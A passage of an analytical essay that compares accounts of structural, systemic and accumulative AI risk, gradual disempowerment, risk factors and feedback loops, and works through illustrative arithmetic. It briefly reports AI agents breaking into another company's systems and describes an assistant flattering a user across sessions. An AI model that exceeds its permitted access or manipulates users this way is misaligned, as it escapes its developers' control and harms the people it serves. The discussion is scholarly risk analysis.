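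Suppose that ten companies are developing a dangerous kind of AI and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 18.3%. What happens when one company stops depends on how the others respond:

| Change | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
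| One company stops | 16.6% |
| One stops, and an equally careful rival takes its place | 18.3% |
| One stops, and a rival with a 3% chance takes its place | 19.1% |
| One stops, and the other nine feel less pressure and halve their own chances | 8.6% |
| All ten continue, under a rule that halves every company's chance | 9.6% |

The result of the test is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how the other companies respond. If none of them responds, the company that stops removes about a tenth of the total risk, a small but real reduction. If a rival takes its place, the total risk stays the same or rises slightly. If the others relax, one company's restraint does more good than a rule that binds all ten. An analyst who calls the risk structural is assuming something about these responses and should state that assumption.

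The result of the test also depends on how the risk is spread among the companies. Suppose instead that one reckless company has a 15% chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have a 0.4% chance each. The total risk is 18.0%, almost the same as before, but stopping the reckless company would cut it to 3.5% if nobody took its place. Most of the risk therefore isn't structural by this test, even though the ten companies may compete just as fiercely.

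The test can also give different answers before and after a disaster. Beforehand, nobody knows which of the ten companies will cause one, so stopping any particular company helps only a little. Once a disaster has happened, it is clear that stopping the company responsible would have prevented it. In the Uber crash, for example, NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, so changing one person's behaviour could have saved Herzberg. Yet replacing that operator beforehand might have changed little, because people who supervise automation for long periods tend to become complacent, and Uber had no adequate way to deal with this. The answer changes again if Uber itself counts as the agent, because one decision by the company, to leave Volvo's brake on, would probably have prevented the crash.

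Where the test shows that one agent can do little, the remedy has to change the behaviour of many agents at once, as the rule in the table does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that legislatures, agencies and courts can impose such a rule within a country, although regulators often lack the money and expertise. No comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the machines' speed. A government that reasons this way may build such weapons even if it dislikes them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from two agreements in which states jointly restrained themselves, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone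 layer.

### A perspective or a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective on risk, but other writers soon began to treat it as a third kind of risk, alongside accident and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists all three and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks.

Clarke and Whittlestone say that taking a structural perspective on a risk means examining how incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. Since an analyst can do this for any risk, they argue that the perspective does not pick out a set of risks, and that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. They would rather ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how far changing people's incentives would reduce it.

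They describe two groups of risks that the structural perspective reveals, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash, which they say was also partly an accident. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include the exposure of nuclear weapons, since the immediate cause of any resulting war need not involve AI. Both groups overlap with the accident and misuse categories, so one event can belong under several headings.

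Kilian's classification has three classes. In the first, some feature of society comes before the AI hazard, as when a company releases an untested model because it is racing a competitor. In the second, the AI system comes first and changes society, as when AI undermines nuclear deterrence. The third is harmful feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. His main example is the race to develop AI. Companies hurry because their competitors do, governments invest because they fear other governments, and the investment makes the companies hurry more.

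The classes do not separate the cases. Kilian admits that sorting risks by what comes first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others. He also says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which would put them all in the third class. He keeps that class separate because loops are especially likely to drive escalation. This is a good reason to look for loops, but it doesn't help an analyst classify a case. Later in the paper he allows that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective, which is Clarke and Whittlestone's view.

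Google DeepMind's researchers needed a working definition to decide which risks to tackle with technical methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, divides risks into misuse, misalignment (where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. The opening summary uses a version of the one-agent test, defining structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The main text instead defines them as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that extend over so long a period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

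These two definitions can give opposite answers. The Flash Crash of 2010 came partly from interactions among trading programs, and changing one of them might well not have stopped it, so it is plausibly a structural risk under the summary's definition. But it was over within the hour, so people did not have plenty of time to respond, and it fails the main text's definition. The reverse can happen with one of the paper's own examples, in which everyone relies on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions and society's values stop changing. Nobody intends this and it happens slowly, so it fits the main text's definition. But if there is only one assistant, changing it might prevent the harm, and the example then fails the summary's definition.

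Shah and colleagues would not be much troubled by this. They say their four areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps, and are meant to group risks that call for similar remedies. That is a reasonable way to divide work inside a company. It becomes a problem only if someone later treats the areas as a complete list of risks and uses the label "structural" to decide who is responsible for each risk.

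### Four cases under four accounts

Two cases besides the nuclear case and the Uber crash are useful for comparing these accounts. In the first, somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. In the second, governments and businesses leave more and more decisions to AI because those that do so work faster and more cheaply, until people have little control over the result. The table shows how each case would probably be classified under each account, based on the account's definition where the work does not discuss the case. The "direction of influence" column follows Clarke and Whittlestone, the next follows Kilian, and the last uses the definition in the main text of the DeepMind paper.

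| Case | One-agent test | Direction of influence | Prior causes and loops | No intent, long timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exposes hidden nuclear weapons | Largely structural: a state that gives up tracking still has to fear its rival | AI changes structure | Prior AI cause | Unclear: the balance erodes slowly, but a leader launches on purpose |
| Uber crash | Depends on whether the agent is the operator or the company | Structure changes AI, and partly an accident | Prior structural cause | Mistake, with slower causes behind it |
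| AI-aided bioweapon design | Depends on how many others could do the same | AI changes structure, and misuse | Prior AI cause | Misuse, because the user intends harm |
| Growing reliance on AI decisions | Structural: a firm that refuses loses business to one that does not | Structure changes AI | Prior structural cause and feedback loop | Structural |

Growing reliance on AI is the only effect on which the accounts agree. It involves no single moment of failure, and Clarke and Whittlestone say that people could lose control this way without malice or incompetence, because firms and armies would have to hand over decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. Shah and colleagues list it among structural risks as a gradual loss of human control. Kilian discusses it twice, once as a result of the incentive to adopt the latest technology and once as a loop in which AI systems' output becomes their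 input and narrows the choices people consider. Its fit with both descriptions further suggests that his classes describe parts of a pathway better than they describe whole risks.

Kilian disagrees most sharply with Shah and colleagues about biological weapons. He uses the design of a bioweapon as an example of a prior AI cause because, he reasons, AI changes who is able to do such things. In one experiment, researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons in less than six hours. Kilian argues that when many more people can do that, the balance of power between attackers and everyone else has shifted. Shah and colleagues classify the same case as misuse because they sort risks by who intends harm, and they discuss it under restricting access to dangerous capabilities.

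DeepMind's and Kilian's definitions both describe the bioweapons case correctly. An attacker who uses a model is misusing it, and a rise from ten potential attackers to thousands is a structural change. But the choice of label affects what a company's promises cover. If a company promised to analyse misuse and leave structural risks to others, bioweapons would be covered under DeepMind's definition and arguably not under Kilian's. Such a promise therefore needs to list the pathways it covers.

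The nuclear case shows a weakness in defining structural risks by the absence of intent. The leader who orders a first strike intends to destroy the other side's weapons, and perhaps its cities, but nobody intended the situation that made the order look sensible. The definition therefore covers the case only if "harm" refers to the whole war, which neither side wanted, rather than to the strike. Zwetsloot and Dafoe regarded the nuclear case as a leading example of structural risk, so a definition that might exclude it departs from theirs.

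### Is most of the risk structural?

David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes much further than any of these accounts. His January 2023 post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and compares it to climate change. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little more risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He therefore expects companies to release AI systems recklessly unless regulation stops them. He says even the best-known stories about AI escaping human control depend on races between developers and on teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

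He therefore objects to sorting risks into "accident" and "misuse" alone, which leaves out a company that knew of a danger and went ahead. The replies under the post found several faults with this:

- John Wentworth wrote that in engineering an "accident" is usually an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, so the word does not suggest bad luck. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose official investigators assigned plenty of blame.
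- Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, thought that "structural" was the word that let people off. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like nobody's fault.
- Byrnes also defended the distinction itself. Many newcomers assume that a catastrophe would need someone who wanted it, and he needs some way to tell them that an AI system could kill everyone although the people who switched it on wanted nothing of the kind.

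Krueger called Shah's remark "a good point" but still preferred to talk about structure, because people who hear "accident" tend to conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and they miss the incentives for developers to be less careful. He also insisted that a side effect someone knows about in advance isn't an accident. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined a war in which two countries' AI systems each try to win, as their generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

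Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of words, as Byrnes suspected. But Shah's objection matters for more than vocabulary, because his own team's account brought in blame two years later. A diagram in the DeepMind paper describes structural risks as harms "where no single agent is at fault". Yet an agent can be at fault and still be unable to change the outcome alone. Each of the ten companies in the earlier example may be reckless, and nine would still be reckless if one stopped, so calling their combined risk structural should not excuse any of them.

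The claim that the large majority of the risk is structural is harder to defend. Clarke and Whittlestone's post, which Krueger recommends as a good primer, argues against stating such proportions at all, and this seems right. Suppose a disaster will happen only if a company is in a hurry and its model has a dangerous flaw. Removing either the hurry or the flaw would prevent the disaster, so one person could say that 100% of the risk is structural and another that 100% is technical. Both would be correct, even though the figures add up to 200%. Krueger may well be right that incentives contribute to most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that better engineering would achieve little.

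Such a broad claim also makes the word "structural" of little use in deciding which risks to analyze. If nearly every risk is structural, an analyst who includes structural risks has to include nearly everything, and one who excludes them has almost nothing left to analyze. Clarke came to doubt the vocabulary too. In a later comment under the post with Whittlestone, he wrote that it mostly adds confusing abstraction. He wanted people to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of the three.

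For each pathway, an analyst can estimate how far the risk would fall if one agent changed and how far it would fall if the incentives changed for everyone. In the example of the ten companies, stopping one removes about 9% of the risk if nobody responds, while the rule that halves every company's chance removes about 48%. A regulator would learn more from these two estimates than from the label "structural", and could also see when the label is misleading, as in the case where a single reckless company accounts for most of the danger. Real estimates would be much rougher, because analysts have to guess how competitors will behave.

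### A dropped pledge and several pauses in 2026

If competition matters as much as Krueger thinks, AI companies should find it hard to hold back on their own. Events in 2026 provided evidence for and against this.

In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The third row of the table about the ten companies is based on the same reasoning, that a company that stops while a rival is close behind may give up its place without reducing the risk.

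Six months later, both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI did hold back. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI went further and stopped other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

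The pauses count against the strongest version of the structural view, on which competition leaves a company no choice, because no rival had agreed to stop first. They are weaker evidence against the moderate version, because the August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' training. OpenAI also had some incentives to pause, since it was responding to failures of its own agents that could have brought it lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

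A defender of the structural view could use that last point to explain the pauses away. But if incentives can explain either a decision to carry on or a decision to stop, neither decision is evidence for the theory. To learn anything from such decisions, an analyst has to say beforehand which incentives are stronger. A long pause by a company that was losing customers to its rivals, and whose own systems had not just failed, would be much harder to reconcile with the view that companies cannot hold back alone.

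## Systemic and accumulating effects

A risk can be systemic without being structural, and vice versa, although people often use the two words interchangeably. If AI exposes two countries' hidden nuclear weapons, the balance of power between them shifts, which is a structural effect even if only two governments have the technology. Economists call a risk systemic when one bank's bankruptcy can ruin another that had lent it money, even if nobody's incentives have changed. "Systemic" also has at least two other meanings in writing about AI, and each adds different harms to a risk analysis.

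### Three meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that a failure will spread between connected institutions. Suppose bank A goes bankrupt while owing $8 billion to bank B, which has only $5 billion in capital to absorb losses. Bank B fails too, and the banks that lent to B are in trouble even if they never dealt with A. AI could cause many failures at once without their spreading from one institution to another. If a thousand hospitals rely on the same model, one fault in it could disrupt them all on the same morning. Using several different models would help, but limiting what the hospitals owe or send to each other would not.

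Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from widespread use of general-purpose AI. Their 2026 report covers two of them, labour market disruption and loss of human autonomy.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build products on the model.

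Suppose someone uses one of the most advanced models to design a dangerous virus. EU law treats this as a systemic risk because it comes from what the leading models can do and threatens public health on a large scale. The EU's Code of Practice for such models also lists biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues classify the same case as malicious use rather than systemic risk. In the financial sense, it would be systemic only if the harm spread through the financial system, for example if the epidemic bankrupted an insurer whose failure brought down banks.

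By contrast, the translator whose fees fall because all her competitors use AI suffers a systemic harm in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because her loss is part of the disruption of the labour market. But if older and weaker models translate well enough to cause that loss, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and falls outside the EU definition. A company that promises to manage "systemic risks" as the Act defines them may therefore have promised nothing about translators' incomes.

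### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing on existential risk describes a sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not a series of lesser events that add up to something terrible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and argues that it overlooks how smaller harms, usually discussed as AI ethics, could accumulate until society passes a critical threshold. In her scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a series of events leads to a collapse.

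A simple model shows why an analyst might miss accumulating harm. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 10, and small harms from AI lower that limit by 1 each year. In the second year, the limit is 8, so the society survives a banking panic of size 6 with some damage. In the fifth year, the limit is 5, and an identical panic causes the society to collapse. An analyst who studied only the earlier panic would conclude that such panics are survivable, while one who studied only a single year's small harms would find that they lowered the limit by 1, which seems tolerable.

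An accumulative risk can therefore end in a dramatic event, but that event isn't decisive, because it would have done much less harm a few years earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of lesser disruptions that weakens society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". However, the pathway it then maps hardly needs a trigger. AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive.

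In the model, nothing restores the limit. Real societies repair some of the damage between shocks, and if they repaired one unit a year, the limit would stay at 10. Whether small harms accumulate depends on both how many there are and how fast people recover from them, so even a long list of harms cannot show that a threshold is getting closer.

### What social media suggests about chatbots

Harm might also accumulate as one person uses a chatbot. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) define accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer who saw only that answer would approve it. But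 over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and adapt to the explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider any other.

Harm can accumulate across interactions without any single answer being faulty, so counting faulty answers would not detect it. The order of interactions can also matter, because a request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Details that are harmless separately can be revealing in combination. A user might mention her street in March, her employer in May and her holiday dates in July, and a burglar with all three could work out when her home will be empty.

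Research on social media provides evidence that repeated feedback can change behaviour even when each message is acceptable. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it later. In another, social media use was associated with higher well-being for some adolescents and lower well-being for others, while many showed little or no association. An average across users can therefore hide a group that is doing badly. Neither study shows that chatbots have the same effects.

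Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots may influence people more closely than social media does. A social media feed mostly selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new reply to the user's latest objection. Some chatbots remember earlier sessions, and the same chatbot may advise a person about work, marriage and shopping. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and say that the studies they cite do not establish the whole loop from flattery to disclosure to manipulation. They also note that repetition can do good, as when it helps someone learn.

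"Trajectory neglect" is a term for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. These harms rarely produce a single event that attracts attention. They are also hard to attribute, since an isolated person who uses a chatbot may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Measuring them is hard because someone has to decide which changes count as harm and over what period. A developer who finds no bad answers in a sample therefore hasn't shown that years of use are safe.

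That conclusion seems right, but Li and colleagues also say that accumulative risks deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do", and their argument about visibility doesn't support this comparison. People may well overlook a large harm because it is slow, but some slow harms may go unnoticed because they are small. To compare the two kinds of risk, an analyst would need evidence about how much harm accumulates and for how many people.

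### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could accumulate even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent, and that AI reduces that need. Each step looks harmless or even beneficial, and by the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer be able to.

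The argument starts from how much today's institutions depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, but AI systems could keep spreading a belief however much it harmed people.

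Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence that governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on them comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less reason to listen to everyone else. Norway is an awkward case for this theory, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains a generous democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still relies on its citizens for taxes and to staff its ministries and army. Governments also support pensioners and disabled people who will never pay much tax again. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, no existing country shows what happens when a state no longer needs its people at all, so their evidence can't tell us how much less responsive such a state would be.

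Many economists would question whether AI will reduce the need for people, because new jobs appeared when earlier machines destroyed old ones. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI may learn to do that too, along with any new jobs that appear.

A better objection is that people's work could become more valuable as AI improves, provided that some essential tasks still need people. If AI makes it a hundred times cheaper to design a bridge but only a human engineer may approve the design, such engineers will be in great demand. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that this could happen for a time. In a simplified model of theirs, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. High wages over the next few years would therefore not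 refute their argument. The objection succeeds only if some essential tasks stay with people permanently, either because AI cannot do them or because the law reserves them for people, and job figures cannot yet show whether any will.

A government can also need less work from people without needing less of their consent. A democratic government whose voters are all unemployed still has to win elections. The argument therefore relies heavily on Kulveit and colleagues' predictions about the police and the army. They expect AI to help governments watch people, foresee unrest and replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Without these changes, people who had lost their economic importance could still vote, protest and rebel.

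Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to continue because each step will make sense to the people who take it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers gets cheaper parts, a ministry issues permits faster, and a lonely person finds a patient companion. Anyone who refuses risks losing to competitors that use AI. Remedies may also cause trouble elsewhere. For example, if the government pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes.

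Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that strengthens a risk but not feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise. Workers could strike against automation, for instance, and some countries could ban systems that others adopt. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI might cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, so a smooth loss of human power is unlikely.

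The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But that example also supports Jedlička, because many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places. People seem to need something to notice before they resist. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, for instance, followed a break-in by its own agents, but a gradual transfer of decisions to AI might involve no such event.

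Some of the steps, however, would be easy to notice. If a government replaced its soldiers with machines that only the president could command, a legislature could recognise the danger and refuse to pay for them. An analyst may learn more by looking for steps like this, which take away people's ability to reverse the other steps, than by assuming that every use of AI contributes equally.

The claim that the loss of power could be permanent depends on the same point. People have regained lost power before, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that they could do so because their rulers still needed them. Strikes work only if nobody else can do the work, and mutinies require human soldiers, so neither would work once AI replaces both workers and soldiers.

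Kulveit and colleagues assume that most AI systems do roughly what their owners ask. If so, people would have the power to stop the systems but would lack the agreement to do it. Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition prevents such agreement, because each owner's system follows instructions to beat the others. That may be right, but failures to agree are often reversible, and nobody has shown when this one would become permanent. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so some might keep human institutions that others could copy.

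The result could also vary in severity. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot get food or energy because AI systems outbid them, from relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer have much influence. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and have wider connections than ever, yet remain marginal within modern states. They consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss because people could no longer choose their own future, but someone who cares mainly about how well people live might not call it a catastrophe.

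This pathway requires all of these claims to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each of four claims has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. These figures are illustrative, but even a much lower chance of a loss on this scale would justify studying it. An analysis of a single model is poorly suited to this, because thousands of organisations would have to adopt AI before people lost their influence, and removing any one model would barely change the result.

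### Risk factors and double counting

Some effects of AI matter mainly because they make other disasters more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the idea of a risk factor from Ord. A risk factor is a situation or event that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a great-power war. Humanity would probably survive it, but a losing government might use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

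Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even the AI of 2022 could act as a risk factor. Algorithms that promote false stories about vaccines could weaken the response to the next pandemic. Rivalry over AI could raise tension between nuclear states and encourage developers to neglect safety. AI does not make an asteroid impact more likely, but a badly divided society might prepare for one less well. The paper describes these pathways without estimating how strong they are. It also mostly leaves out ways AI could reduce the same dangers, so it does not show whether AI raises the total risk.

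The difficulty with risk factors comes when someone adds up the dangers. Suppose that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 5% if there is such a war and 0.5% if there is not. (All these figures are invented.) The overall chance of a nuclear catastrophe is then:

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1.4%

Now suppose that rivalry over AI raises the chance of war to 30%:

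0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 1.85%

AI has added 0.45 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. An analyst can accurately report this as a risk from AI or as part of the risk from nuclear weapons. But if a table lists both "AI rivalry" at 0.45% and "nuclear catastrophe" at 1.85%, adding the rows gives 2.3%. The true total is 1.85%, because the nuclear row already includes the 0.45%.

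Leaving AI rivalry out altogether would be a different mistake. People who study nuclear weapons might take the chance of war as given, and people who study AI might regard war as a matter for diplomats, so neither group would notice that calming the rivalry could remove nearly a quarter of the nuclear risk. It is safer to keep two lists. The first gives the chance of each catastrophe and counts each event only once, so its figures can be added. The second gives the amount each risk factor contributes to those catastrophes, and these amounts should not be added to the total.

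A risk factor can also cause harm directly. A great-power war might kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and an analysis of deaths should count them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the spread of falsehoods mainly as a risk factor, but report that some scholars consider it an existential risk in its own right, because it could lead to a world where truth no longer means anything. An analyst can include both possibilities as long as the outcomes differ, such as people dying in a pandemic because they distrusted health officials, and a society permanently losing the ability to tell what is true.

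Analysts can also count a risk twice when they add to published estimates. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten. If that estimate already accounts for developers who cut corners in a race, adding "AI race" as a further risk counts the race twice.

### Energy use and oil wells

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect AI with climate change in two ways that are easy to confuse. Training a model uses a lot of energy, and companies use AI to find and extract oil and gas. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) build their expert assessment, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, around this difference. They distinguish AI's direct footprint, which comes from making, running and discarding hardware, from what they call its systemic environmental risks, which come mostly from changes in other industries that adopt AI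 and from the feedback that follows.

AI's direct carbon footprint is large and comparatively easy to estimate. The AI company Mistral estimated that making the hardware for its Large 2 model caused greenhouse-gas emissions equivalent to 2,244 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This was 11% of the model's total, which was therefore about 20,400 tonnes. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the total equals the emissions from about 51,000 barrels. An oil field that produces 10,000 barrels a day would produce that much oil in just over five days.

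An analysis that counts only a data centre's electricity use leaves out emissions from oil that AI helps companies find. If AI leads a company to a field it would otherwise have missed, these emissions could far exceed those from the electricity the AI used. A petroleum engineer told Schön and colleagues that India's state oil company had used AI to choose three drilling sites and that all three wells were productive. The engineer did not say how many productive wells the company would have found without AI, which is the baseline for measuring AI's effect. Some of the new oil would replace oil from elsewhere, so total emissions would rise by less than the amount released by burning the new oil.

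AI can also reduce emissions, for example by detecting leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The effect of efficiency gains is harder to judge because of the rebound effect, in which people respond to a saving by consuming more. Suppose a delivery firm delivers 100 parcels a day using one litre of fuel per parcel, and better route planning cuts this to 0.8 litres. With the same number of parcels, the firm saves 20 litres a day. If faster and cheaper delivery raises orders to 110, the firm uses 88 litres and saves 12. If orders reach 130, it uses 104 litres, more than before.

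Schön and colleagues call this a direct rebound effect, because people use more of the service that became more efficient. In an indirect rebound, customers spend the money they saved on something else, such as a flight. In an economy-wide rebound, AI makes the economy grow, and people consume more energy and materials overall. The calculation becomes less certain with each type, because the customer who takes the flight may have had other reasons to travel.

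The assessment makes a good case that these pathways exist but gives little information about their size. Schön and colleagues combined a review of published work with six interviews, only two of them about oil and gas, and they say the interviews are illustrations and do not show how common anything is. Their main industrial example of a rebound is Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large gains in efficiency, partly because the gains encouraged new uses. This suggests a rebound, but Meta was also expanding for other reasons, and demand might have risen even faster if its systems had stayed inefficient.

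An expert on climate technology policy told Schön and colleagues how AI's direct footprint and its wider effects might reinforce each other. Oil and gas companies use AI to produce more and stay competitive for longer, while developers of some new data centres want their own gas connections to generate electricity on site. If this continues, AI will help lower the cost of gas and become a major source of demand for it. Emissions figures for the data centres would include the gas they burn, but not the extra gas that AI helps companies sell to other customers.

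## Where to cut causal chains and feedback loops

Gas companies can use AI to produce more gas, which data centres then burn to run AI. This feedback loop can continue for years, so an analyst tracing its effects has no natural place to stop. Stopping at any point omits part of the total effect, called the truncation error. Simple arithmetic often gives a fair idea of its size.

### How much of a loop the first pass captures

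In a hypothetical example, AI-aided drilling adds 100 tonnes of emissions and makes gas cheaper. The lower price attracts data centres, whose demand leads to another 50 tonnes, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 200 tonnes, so an analyst who stops after the first round reports half of it.

More generally, if each pass around the loop has a fraction *g* of the previous pass's effect, the total effect is 1/(1 − *g*) times that of the first pass, and the first *k* passes account for a fraction 1 − *g*ᵏ of that total. Engineers call *g* the loop's gain.

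| Gain *g* | Total, as a multiple of the first pass | Captured by one pass | Captured by three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 40% | 78.4% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 27.1% |
| 1 or more | No finite total | Depends on the period | Depends on the period |

To capture 90% of the effect, an analyst would need to trace four passes at a gain of 0.5 and 22 at a gain of 0.9. Analysts are unlikely to trace 22 passes, but they can calculate the effect that remains after any pass by multiplying that pass's effect by *g*/(1 − *g*). At a gain of 0.5, the remainder is as large as the effect of the last pass, and at 0.9 it is nine times as large.

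Small errors in estimating the gain matter much more when the gain is close to 1. If the true gain is 0.55, using 0.5 gives a total of 2 instead of 2.2. If the true gain is 0.95, using 0.9 gives a total of 10 instead of 20. For strong loops, estimating the gain is therefore usually a better use of effort than describing another round in detail.

At a gain of 1 or more, each pass around the loop adds at least as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit as more passes are counted. The total then depends on how long a period the analysis covers. No real quantity grows forever, so a gain above 1 has to fall eventually, but it may stay above 1 long enough to matter.

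Some loops weaken their own cause, so their gain is negative. Suppose the flaw-finding model causes 100 break-ins, which prompt hospitals to make repairs that prevent 50 others, and the drop in break-ins then makes hospitals careless enough to allow another 25. If this pattern continues, the gain is −0.5 and the total approaches 67 break-ins. An analyst who counts only the first 100 overstates the harm by half. Cutting a loop short can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

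### Competition between developers

The race between AI developers is also a feedback loop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

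Suppose every team chooses the same safety level *s* without knowing any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If µ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is zero with one team, 50% with two and 80% with five.

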